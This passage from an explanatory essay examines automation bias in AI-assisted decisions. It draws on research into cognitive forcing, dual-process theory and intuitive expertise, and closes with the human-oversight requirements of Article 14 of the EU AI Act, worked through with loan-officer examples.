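| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 9% | 26% | 8% | 29% |
| Best complete answer when the AI was wrong | 3% | 6% | 2% | 11% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | 50% | 37% | 77% | 57% |
| Trust, out of 5 | 3.93 | 3.93 | 3.89 | 3.56 |

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing people to think before they accept AI advice benefited those with a high need for cognition more. For the complete answer, only the high-need group improved significantly. But both groups got significantly better at finding the right ingredient, by 17 percentage points in the low-need group and 21 in the high-need group. A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other do not prove that the groups differ, and Buçinca and colleagues report no direct test of the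 difference. The experiment therefore shows that forcing helped both groups spot the AI's errors, but only suggests that it helped the high-need group more.

Among participants who saw the AI's advice immediately, those with a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy thinking, accepted the AI's wrong ingredient more often than those with a low need. The two groups chose the right ingredient about equally rarely, and the low-need group more often picked a different wrong one.

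Participants with a high need for cognition also liked and trusted the forcing designs less than immediate advice, while those with a low need rated both about the same. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who get less enjoyment from thinking might therefore accept even stricter designs and benefit from them.

### The argument from two kinds of thinking

Buçinca and colleagues based their designs on dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast thinking (System 1) from slow thinking (System 2). They argue that people seldom analyse each AI suggestion and instead follow a general shortcut, such as "this AI is usually right". Such shortcuts come from System 1 and can lead to errors, so a design that engages System 2 should reduce them. They add that System 1 is not always bad and that experts depend on it. Each step of this argument needs evidence.

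Accepting advice quickly does not prove that someone used System 1. Evans and Stanovich (2013) defend dual-process theory in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, but they list "fast means System 1" among its common misunderstandings. For example, a loan officer might work out that checking loans under $5,000 costs more than it saves, then approve ten of them in a minute the next morning. Each approval is fast but follows from a deliberate calculation, and slowing her down would make her repeat it.

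Evans and Stanovich have also replaced the names System 1 and System 2 with Type 1 and Type 2 processes, because the old names wrongly suggest that the brain contains exactly two systems. They define Type 2 thinking by its use of working memory, the limited store in which people hold information while they reason, and by its role in letting people think about hypothetical situations. Type 1 processes run automatically and produce a default answer, which Type 2 thinking may correct. Speed, awareness and error often go along with one type or the other, but they do not define it. Need for cognition describes how willingly people put effort into Type 2 thinking, which can itself be quick and careless.

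Kruglanski and Gigerenzer rejected the division between intuition and deliberation, arguing that both follow rules and so one theory can cover both. They also pointed out that six either-or features, such as fast or slow and conscious or unconscious, can combine in 64 ways, whereas a strict two-system theory would allow only two of these combinations. Evans and Stanovich replied that no particular theorist claims the features always go together. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on their article, objects that their resulting model looks much like the single-process account they oppose.

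The best evidence Evans and Stanovich offer comes from experiments on logic. For example, the premises that nothing addictive is cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap do not imply that some addictive things are not cigarettes. Yet people accepted invalid arguments 71 per cent of the time when the conclusion was believable, as it is here, and only 10 per cent when it was not. When people had little time, or had to keep something else in mind, logic influenced their answers less and believability influenced them more. They fell back on believability as a default, rather than just making more random errors, as would be expected if the task had only become harder.

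Researchers could test the first step of the argument about AI in the same way, by asking participants to remember a string of digits while judging AI suggestions. If accepting the AI's suggestion is an automatic default, the extra burden should make people accept more wrong suggestions, while other errors should rise less. Buçinca and colleagues' experiment did not test this, because it did not interfere with working memory.

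### Do shortcuts cause the errors?

Many errors in the meal experiment did not come from a shortcut. When the AI was wrong, participants named an ingredient that was neither correct nor the AI's suggestion about as often with forcing (26 per cent of answers) as with immediate advice (27 per cent). People working without AI found the right ingredient less than half the time, probably because many did not know which foods contain the most carbohydrate, which a pause could not teach them.

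Shortcuts also produce many right answers. According to Evans and Stanovich, the most persistent misunderstanding of dual-process theory is that Type 1 thinking causes all errors and Type 2 thinking always gets things right. They distinguish benign environments from hostile ones. In a benign environment, a person has useful cues that she has practised using, and nobody else is exploiting her reliance on them. An environment is hostile when it lacks such cues, or when others learn which cues people respond to and arrange them for their own benefit, as advertisers do.

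The length of an answer can be a useful cue when a colleague gives it, but can mislead when the answer comes from a chatbot trained to please raters. Such training can make the environment hostile to this shortcut even if the developer doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

It is also unclear whether the forcing designs made people think harder. Participants rated the task about equally difficult with forcing (2.84 out of 5) and with immediate advice (2.86). Under the asking design, people who never clicked the button worked alone, so they could avoid the AI's errors without examining them. Under the deciding-first design, people could keep their original answers. Forcing might also work by making thoughtless acceptance take more effort, as Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest.

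Extra thought helps most when a person already has the means to find the error. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20, so the ball must cost 5 cents. Fifty per cent of students at top American universities give the wrong answer, as do 90 per cent at somewhat less selective ones. They could correct it with a few seconds of checking, because the puzzle contains everything they need. By contrast, a loan officer who suspects that an applicant's income is irregular needs the bank statements to find out, however long she thinks about it.

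### When intuition deserves trust

If neither speed nor System 1 identifies bad judgements, a designer needs another way to decide which judgements to interrupt. Kahneman and Klein offer one in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, and Klein had studied how firefighters and other professionals use it successfully. They expected to disagree but largely agreed on when intuition works.

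Herbert Simon described skilled intuition as recognition, in which something in the situation reminds the expert of what she already knows. This requires an environment regular enough to provide valid cues, and enough practice with feedback for the person to learn them. For example, nurses in a neonatal unit could recognise life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although they could not at first explain how. Researchers who questioned them about particular cases identified the signs they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. If the nurses had been required to write down their reasons before calling a doctor, they might have been slower to act on a correct judgement.

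Stock traders have less reason to trust their intuitions. If public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it, so traders have little to learn to recognise. Long-term political forecasters have the same problem. Tetlock followed such experts for fifteen years and found that their predictions were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe a physician in the early twentieth century who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues to confirm his suspicion, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease he had predicted. Similarly, if a bank charges higher interest to applicants whom its AI marks as risky, some could miss payments because of the extra interest, and the loan officers could conclude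 that the AI was right.

People cannot tell whether an intuition is skilled from how confident they feel. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt confident that he could predict how each would perform. Statistics from the training school indicated that the assessments were almost worthless, but he remained just as confident in individual cases. He and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how well the available information fits together, even if it is redundant or weak. An AI explanation that lists "steady income", "regular salary" and "stable employment" may make a loan officer more confident than a single reason would, although all three may come from the same line of the application form.

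### Two people who use AI every day

Suppose a programmer accepts 40 code suggestions a day from an AI and runs each one immediately. One in ten fails, so she sees four failures a day, or about 80 in a month of 20 working days. If the AI tends to fail in recognisable ways, for example by calling functions that no longer exist, she can learn to spot such suggestions quickly. Her judgements then meet both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Making her wait 30 seconds for each suggestion would take up 20 minutes of her day, mostly to prevent errors that she would discover anyway.

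The loan officer approves 200 applications a month, 8 of them wrongly. If bad loans take two years to show up, she will have approved 4,800 applications before she learns about the errors from her first month. The bank may have replaced the system by then. Her glance may feel as reliable as the programmer's, but she has had almost no chance to find out whether it is.

A pause probably won't help the officer much unless she uses it to look at something new. If she spends 30 seconds thinking about the same short explanation, she will judge it by the same untested impressions. She would learn more from past files whose outcomes the bank already knows, provided the system's errors follow a pattern. If it makes errors at random, or if each update changes which errors it makes, feedback on old cases will not help her recognise new errors.

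The programmer may not learn about a security hole until an attacker finds it, because the code may otherwise run perfectly. She can therefore have good intuition about which suggestions will crash but poor intuition about which are safe. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it the rule among professionals. Auditors, for example, may be skilled at judging hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much less so at recognising signs of fraud. Whether to trust an experienced user's intuition therefore depends on whether she has had feedback on that particular kind of error.

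### When thinking defends a wrong answer

Forcing people to think more may achieve nothing, and it may also do harm, because people can use the extra thought to justify an answer they already favour. Evans and Stanovich accept that Type 2 thinking can lead to biases. Kahneman and Klein mention Evans's view that people who think deliberately tend to settle for a satisfactory answer without considering alternatives. They also give the example of people who hear a high figure before estimating the average price of German cars. Expensive makes then come to mind more easily, so these people reason carefully about the average but from a distorted sample of cars.

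AI advice can distort the starting point in the same way. Suppose a bank requires its officers to write two sentences of justification before they accept a recommendation. An officer who sees "steady income, little debt, no missed payments" on the screen can easily turn those reasons into two sentences. Because she has spent time on the file and written an argument for approval, she may feel more certain than if she had just clicked a button, even though she has not learned anything about the applicant. The bank would come closer to the medical practice of ruling out an alternative if it asked her what would make approval a mistake and where in the file she would see it.

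Reading an explanation more closely also helps only if the flaw is visible in it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, most explanations for wrong answers contained no contradiction. The meal experiment was more favourable to forcing people to think because participants could compare the AI's list with the photograph.

Forcing designs may also direct people's attention too narrowly. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (a position paper from 2023) argues that such designs still explain only the AI's decision and give no useful information about other options. For instance, a participant who suspected that the AI had missed the rice had no help in working out a better answer, because she could not see how much carbohydrate replacing the rice would remove.

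Deciding before seeing the advice should make it harder for the AI to shape a person's reasoning, but *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) cites several studies that warn against assuming that this design improves critical thinking. If the AI is usually right, people may become more accurate by moving closer to its answers, including the wrong ones, without examining its advice any more carefully. To tell whether they are thinking more critically, researchers have to look separately at the cases where the AI was wrong.

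### Later experiments

In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), de Jong and colleagues tested a milder form of forcing, in which the AI explains only part of its answer and leaves the rest for the person to work out. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network. In another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Both groups received AI suggestions with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions.

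This seems to conflict with the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, where a fully highlighted path reduced overreliance. The results may differ because a full explanation proves the answer in a maze but not in this task. A person can check that a highlighted path leads to the exit by following it. But if an AI proposes a path with connections of length 3, 4 and 2 as the shortest, adding them up shows only that its length is 9. To know that no other path is shorter, a person has to examine the alternatives. A complete explanation could discourage her from doing so because it looks like a proof, while a partial one gives her a reason to search.

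The evidence on need for cognition is mixed. *Open Questions Towards Skill Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) reports that de Jong and colleagues found effects of need for cognition similar to those in the meal experiment. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes a study of 1,000 students who used ChatGPT. In that study, a general willingness to think mattered more than wanting to know whether a particular claim was accurate. But it examined students' scepticism, so it does not show whether forcing people to think works better for those who enjoy thinking.

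Cau and Spano found no significant difference in accuracy or cognitive load (the mental effort the task required) between people with a low and a high need for cognition. Their 288 participants each decided on eight loan applications, with different kinds of AI help and explanation or with none. Both groups gave the most weight to the loan details, followed by the explanation, and paid the least attention to information about the AI, such as its confidence. Cau and Spano suggest that need for cognition may matter less as tasks become more complex.

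Their study used no forcing. All participants with AI help saw the advice immediately, so the results do not contradict the finding that forcing helped high-need participants. They do cast doubt on how much the trait matters in general. In the meal experiment, high-need participants found the right ingredient 67 per cent of the time and low-need participants 44 per cent. With 288 people divided into two similar groups, their study would almost certainly have detected a gap of 23 points, even with only eight decisions each, but it could easily have missed a gap of three or four.

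People in Cau and Spano's study did rely on the AI more, and reported less mental effort, when its stated confidence was high. How hard a loan officer thinks about a recommendation therefore depends partly on what the screen shows, which a bank can change more easily than the officer's personality. The results give the bank little reason to sort its loan officers by questionnaire and assign stricter screens to those who enjoy thinking less.

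Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found that interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven, made it worse in five and had no explicit effect in six. The interventions were of several kinds, including explanations, so these counts do not give a success rate for forcing. But they give a bank good reason to test a forcing design on files with known outcomes before requiring every officer to use it.

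## Choosing the remedy for the situation

A bank can apply a remedy to every file, for example by making officers wait 30 seconds before they approve anything. It can also require the wait only for files where a quick look is likely to lead to a mistake. The selective wait takes less time and lets officers accept good advice quickly, but someone has to predict which files need it. Researchers have tried to predict this from the AI's confidence, the difficulty of the case and the user's habits.

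### More time when the AI is unsure

*Deciding Fast and Slow* proposes giving people more time when the AI has little confidence in its prediction. The proposal starts from a model of anchoring that adds exponents to Bayes' rule. For an officer who has to approve or refuse a loan, the model gives

odds that approval is right = Pᵞ × Fᵅ × Aᵝ

P is the odds before the officer looks at anything. F measures how strongly the file favours approval over refusal, and A does the same for the AI's recommendation. All three exponents are 1 for someone who follows Bayes' rule. The recommendation counts for too much in anchoring, where β is above 1, as does the officer's earlier opinion in confirmation bias, where γ is above 1.

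Suppose approval and refusal seem equally likely at first (P = 1), and the file makes refusal six times as likely as approval (F = 1/6). A system that is right 80 per cent of the time recommends approval, so A is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. With exponents of 1, the odds of approval are 4/6, a probability of 40 per cent, so the officer should refuse. If β, her exponent on A, is 2, the odds become 16/6, or 73 per cent, and she approves.

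The researchers could not observe β directly, so they measured how often people agreed with the AI. But people might also have agreed often because they had been told the AI was 85 per cent accurate. In the first experiment, its predictions were right only 58.3 per cent of the time, so someone who believed the announced figure would use an A of 5.7 instead of 1.4. She would seem to have a β of about 5, even if she followed Bayes' rule exactly. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how time affects agreement than of anchoring.

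In the first experiment, 47 people predicted whether students would pass a course, using ten facts such as past failures and absences. They saw the AI's prediction straight away, and had to spend 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds on each student. For 8 of the 36 students, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction. Participants rejected 48 per cent of these reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67 per cent when they had 25. The estimate is imprecise, and the extra 15 seconds could have raised the rejection rate by as little as 1.5 percentage points or as much as 27.

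Participants rejected about 10 per cent of the predictions for the other 28 students, however much time they had. The AI was right about 21 of the 36 students, so 7 of these 28 predictions must also have been wrong. Participants therefore caught at most about 40 per cent of these genuine errors. The reversed predictions were probably easier to catch, because the student's record suggested the opposite outcome.

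The researchers then worked out how to divide a limited amount of time. They assumed that extra time never lowers accuracy on low-confidence predictions and never raises it on high-confidence ones. It follows almost directly that the best policy is to spend as little time as possible on high-confidence predictions and the rest on low-confidence ones. For example, with an average of 17.5 seconds per prediction and equal numbers of both kinds, people could get 10 seconds for each high-confidence prediction and 25 for each low-confidence one.

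A second experiment tested this policy with 479 participants and 40 students. The participants knew three facts about each student that the AI did not, including weekly hours of study, so they had a chance to correct it.

| Group | Seconds per student | Right, all students | Right when the AI was wrong and unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, equal time | 17.5 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
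| AI, time assigned at random | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when it was unsure | 10 or 25 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 10 or 25 | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Extra time alone barely helped. Participants caught clearly more of the errors the AI made with low confidence only when the screen also labelled its confidence as low or high. No group saw these labels while having the same amount of time for every student, so the labels may explain the whole improvement. If so, a bank could get the same benefit without making anyone wait. No version made people significantly more accurate overall than the other versions, or more accurate than people who worked without the AI.

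As a side effect of the policy, participants who received extra time without an explanation agreed with 84 per cent of the AI's confident predictions, compared with about 88 per cent in the groups with equal or random time. The researchers suggest that these participants came to distrust the AI because they got a long time to think only when its predictions were weak.

### When the AI is confidently wrong

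This policy fails when the AI is confident but wrong, because it gives people the least time to catch those errors. In the second experiment, the AI was right about 60 per cent of all 40 students and 70 per cent of the 20 it was confident about. It therefore made 6 of its 16 errors with high confidence, and the policy allowed only 10 seconds for each. Even people who had 25 seconds and worked without the AI got these students right only 29.8 per cent of the time, so slightly more time would probably not have helped much.

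The problem could be worse at a bank. A system that assesses self-employed applicants from a few good months may be as confident about them as about salaried applicants. The researchers recommend a minimum time above zero in case the AI's confidence is unreliable, but ten seconds is useless to an officer who needs twenty minutes to review the bank statements. Before it shortens any checks, the bank should test whether the system's confidence predicts its accuracy for each type of applicant.

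Confidence also leaves out how much an error would cost. Suppose the system is wrong on 2 per cent of the loans it is sure about and 20 per cent of the others, and a wrong approval loses the whole loan. The expected loss is $10,000 on a $500,000 loan the system is sure about and $1,000 on a $5,000 loan it is unsure about. If a check is equally likely to catch either error, the officer should spend her time on the larger loan.

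### Help under time pressure

Some people cannot take more time because others are waiting. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked people to play doctors treating sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and a set of rules for choosing a medicine. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a valid but inferior one 20 per cent and a wrong one the remaining 20 per cent. Participants scored 1 point for the best medicine and half a point for an inferior one.

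In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some saw timers for the whole shift and for each alien, with a recommended limit of 60 seconds. The table shows the average results, with overreliance measured as the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that people accepted.

| Help | Score, no timers | Seconds | Overreliance | Score, timers | Seconds | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
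| No AI | 0.66 | 86 | – | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| AI's advice first | 0.77 | 76 | 41% | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Own decision first | 0.79 | 79 | 36% | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

Without timers, it made little difference whether people saw the advice before or after making their own decision. With timers, people who saw the advice first were much faster and scored about as well, but accepted far more bad advice.

At these speeds, a person could treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes if she saw the advice first, but only 22 if she decided first. With the advice first, she would earn about 21.7 points instead of 16.6, but also miss about 7.6 instead of 5.2. Deciding first is better if a missed point does more than about twice as much harm as an earned point does good. The exact ratio is uncertain because the small difference in scores may be due to chance. A hospital that looked only at overreliance would make its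 doctors decide first without weighing this tradeoff.

In the other experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. After working with timers, they seemed to keep their faster habits even when the timers were gone. A hospital therefore cannot assume that its staff will become more careful again as soon as a rush ends.

Swaroop and colleagues also looked for people who would benefit from slowing down. They divided participants into those who often accepted bad advice and those who seldom did. On hard puzzles with timers, deciding before seeing the advice raised the more accepting group's accuracy from 55 to 70 per cent. The other group did about as well either way, and was faster when it saw the advice first. This supports slowing down only some people on some tasks, but the researchers found the pattern by exploring their data and did not test it on new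 participants.

To apply such a rule, a bank would have to know which officers accept too much AI advice. In the experiments, people's overreliance in the first half of the session predicted their overreliance in the second half, while personality questionnaires predicted it only weakly.

Selective help can also change how people treat the advice they still receive. Some participants got a random mix of no advice, advice before their own decision and advice after it. Without timers, they accepted more of the bad advice shown before their decision than people who always saw advice first. With timers, this difference disappeared. If a bank withholds recommendations on risky files, it should check whether its officers become less critical of the recommendations they still get.

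### Learning from data which help to give

In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had an algorithm learn a rule instead of writing one themselves. Participants chose which of two sets of exercises suited a fictional person. They got no help, a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, or a button that showed the recommendation and explanation.

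The researchers first assigned these kinds of help largely at random to 142 people. The algorithm then estimated which kind led to the most correct answers in each of 64 situations. Each situation combined the reason one set of exercises was better, the participant's need for cognition, two measures of their knowledge, and whether the AI was right.

Two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, tested the learned rule. People who received help according to the rule chose the right exercises significantly more often than people who always saw a recommendation and explanation. In the first experiment, participants with a high need for cognition were right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for the AI alone. In the second, those with a low need for cognition were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the AI.

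However, the algorithm had a large advantage because the researchers told it when the AI was wrong, and it learned to withhold advice in many of those cases. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since a bank that knew which recommendations were wrong would correct them. A real system would have to use something like the AI's confidence, and would again fail when the AI was confidently wrong.

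Even with this advantage, people did much worse than they could have. Participants with a high need for cognition were right 59 per cent of the time on their own, and the AI was right on 71.4 per cent of questions. If they had followed the AI whenever it was right and decided alone otherwise, they would have been right on 0.714 + 0.286 × 0.59 = 88 per cent of questions. They did worse partly because the learned rule sometimes showed only an explanation when the AI was right.

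The researchers also trained a rule to help people learn, with less success. They measured learning with later questions that people answered without AI. In the first experiment, the rule helped participants with a low need for cognition learn more than the rule trained for accuracy did. In the second, it made no significant difference to either group.

The same design could affect people differently. Among the first 142 people, those with a low need for cognition clicked the button for advice only 21 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the others, so for many of them the button was almost the same as no help. In the largest experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more from explanations alone than from explanations with recommendations, but they also relied more on the AI when it was wrong. A bank that measured only overreliance would therefore reject the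 design that taught these people more.

### Counting the costs of a remedy

A bank should first establish that a bias does it any harm. Kliegr and colleagues drew the twenty biases and possible remedies in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* from psychology, and wrote that studies of machine learning were still needed.

The bank then has to count the remedy's costs as well as the errors it prevents. The rule for deciding on a single check can be adapted for this. A remedy's average net benefit per file is

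e · g · L − (1 − e) · h · M − t

The error rate e and the losses L and M are the same as in that rule. The remedy leads officers to reject an additional share g of wrong recommendations and h of correct ones. The extra time it takes adds a loss t.

Suppose a mandatory second look leads officers to reject 40 per cent more of the wrong recommendations and 2 per cent more of the correct ones. Accepting a wrong recommendation costs $1,000, rejecting a correct one costs $100, and each second look takes $5 worth of time. Of every 1,000 applicants, 200 are self-employed and 800 are salaried.

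| Applicants | Error rate | Errors prevented, per file | Correct advice lost, per file | Time, per file | Net benefit, all files in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 self-employed | 15% | $60.00 | $1.70 | $5.00 | $10,660 |
| 800 salaried | 1% | $4.00 | $1.98 | $5.00 | −$2,384 |
| 800 salaried, if errors become more common | 5% | $20.00 | $1.90 | $5.00 | $10,480 |

With the error rates in the first two rows, the bank should require the second look only for self-employed applicants. Requiring it for everyone would still be worth $8,276, but that is $2,384 less. The formula also leaves out harms that are harder to measure, such as officers starting to distrust good recommendations or becoming less careful with files that no longer get a second look.

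There are still good reasons to prefer the general rule. The selective rule saves only about $2.40 per file, so it is worthwhile only if sorting the files costs less than that. An auditor can check from a log whether every officer took a second look. To audit a rule with 64 situations, the auditor would have to reconstruct what information the system had about each officer and each applicant. Two applicants with identical files could also get different scrutiny because their officers had answered a personality questionnaire differently.

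The strongest reason for a general rule is that the bank may be wrong about where the errors are. If a software update raises the error rate for salaried applicants to 5 per cent, the selective rule forgoes a benefit of $10,480. With these figures, the selective rule is better on average only if the probability of such a change is below about 19 per cent, and a bank with a new system can rarely be sure of that. It could start with a general rule, narrow it as results come in, and keep checking a random sample of the files it no longer covers in case their error rate rises.

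### Using a bias on purpose

A designer can also use a bias to improve decisions. In the earlier example of house valuations, the best weight for the system's figure was 0.8. Suppose the officers give it only 0.4, so their valuations have a standard error of about $12,600. If the bank shows them the system's figure before they make their own estimate, anchoring might raise the weight to 0.8 and cut the error to about $8,900.

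The extra trust is warranted only while the system stays accurate. If house prices change suddenly and the system's standard error rises from $10,000 to $40,000, the officers' error will be about $32,200 with the higher weight and $20,000 with the old one. The bank therefore has to keep monitoring the system's accuracy.

Danry and colleagues' method of turning explanations into questions leaves people more control. Instead of a statement that an applicant has a steady income, the officer might see the question "If she earned most of this year's income in two months, is her income steady?" The officer has to draw the conclusion herself, and she can answer that the work is seasonal and pays the same every year. But a question can also mislead her. If it mentions only the two good months, it steers her towards refusal as surely as a statement would.

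One objection is that a designer who exploits a bias undermines people's autonomy by changing their decisions without giving them a reason they could accept or reject. One reply is that no screen is neutral, since the system's figure has to appear before the officer's estimate, after it or not at all. That is a reason to choose the order carefully, but not to hide the choice. The bank could tell its officers that the system's figure comes first because it has usually been closer to the sale price. They would then have evidence for giving it more weight, and a reason to stop if the evidence changed.

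A design can be open with people without being less effective. In the experiment on time allocation, the version that told people about the AI's confidence worked better than the one that silently gave them more time.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including those that assess credit. Article 14 addresses automation bias in particular. Under the wording the EU adopted in 2024, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a system must be "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to remain aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much.

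Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that, to their knowledge, the Act is the first EU law to explicitly mention a cognitive bias. They expect some providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to treat the Act's duty on automation bias as a requirement to print a warning. They reject this reading because Article 14 demands effective oversight, and argue that providers must take measures that make automation bias less likely. Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that instructions cannot prevent automation bias supports their argument, since an officer can read the warning and still approve files as before.

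The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the bank decides how many files an officer handles and how much training she gets. The bank is a deployer, an organisation that uses the system. Article 14 places the duty to enable awareness only on providers, while Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier consider it plausible to read the two articles together, so that a bank would also have to enable awareness as far as it controls the causes of the bias.

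The Act does not mention algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may therefore design systems that encourage people to reject too much advice. They suggest that lawmakers may have left it out because they accepted some human error in exchange for human autonomy. But those errors would harm deployers and the people they make decisions about. In the bank's example, a provider who counted only the errors people made by accepting wrong advice would require a second look for every salaried applicant, even when it cost more than it saved.

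The Act exempts some systems that would otherwise count as high-risk, including certain systems that are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Providers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies. If a provider classes a system intended only as support as exempt, Article 14 does not apply to it, even though the system can still change people's decisions through automation bias.

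Meeting the duty may not be enough under the EU's data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions. In its SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice asked whether a loan decision depended decisively on an automated score, even if a person could decide differently. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can count as automated even when the overseers know about automation bias. A bank whose officers almost always follow the score could therefore have a legal problem even if it has trained all of them.

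### How someone could prove automation bias

A breach of Article 14 can lead to a substantial fine, but awareness of automation bias is a state of mind, so it is difficult to prove. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes it as an open challenge to define when overseers recognise this bias. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that evidence of the bias itself could show that a provider or deployer had failed in its duty. One wrong approval would rarely be enough, because an officer can make the same mistake for many other reasons.

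An experiment that recreates the officers' working conditions would give better evidence, but Laux and Ruschemeier expect it to cost too much in most legal cases. They think courts will rely mainly on experts, who could examine what officers knew about the bias and look for suspiciously quick decisions in the system's records. A quick decision is weak evidence of bias on its own, since some small loans are not worth checking.

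Before any dispute arises, a bank could run a small experiment in which it gives officers past files that the system got wrong and hides the recommendation from a random half of the officers. If 60 per cent of those who see a recommendation to approve follow it, and 20 per cent of the others approve, the recommendation has raised the approval rate by 40 percentage points. This proves influence, but to prove bias, the expert would still have to compare the officers' decisions with a rational benchmark.

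Sometimes nobody can say what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system whose provider considers it fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. If the system selects four of ten men and three of ten women, the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, and the system fails the test. An overseer may still judge the selection fair after reading the applications, and EU discrimination law does not require her to follow the provider's threshold. An expert then has no agreed answer to use in judging whether the overseer relied on the system too much.

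Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for the Act should refer to the current state of research on automation bias. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to update their measures as the evidence changed. A standard could also include a checklist of causes and remedies, which would be cheaper than testing every system but less certain to work. To address people who reject too much advice as well as those who accept too much, the standard would have to cover algorithm aversion.

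Banks and providers have more time to prepare than the original Act gave them. According to the National Law Review, an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The law firm CMS reports that the new date for high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028. Older guidance needs checking against the amended Act. For example, the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, refers to a June 2024 version of the Act.

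The later date, December 2027, may still be too soon for a bank to measure its officers' reliance on AI using real loans. If bad loans take two years to show up, a bank that began recording its officers' first judgements in October 2026 would not know by then how most of those loans had turned out. Until it knew, it would have to test its officers on older files.
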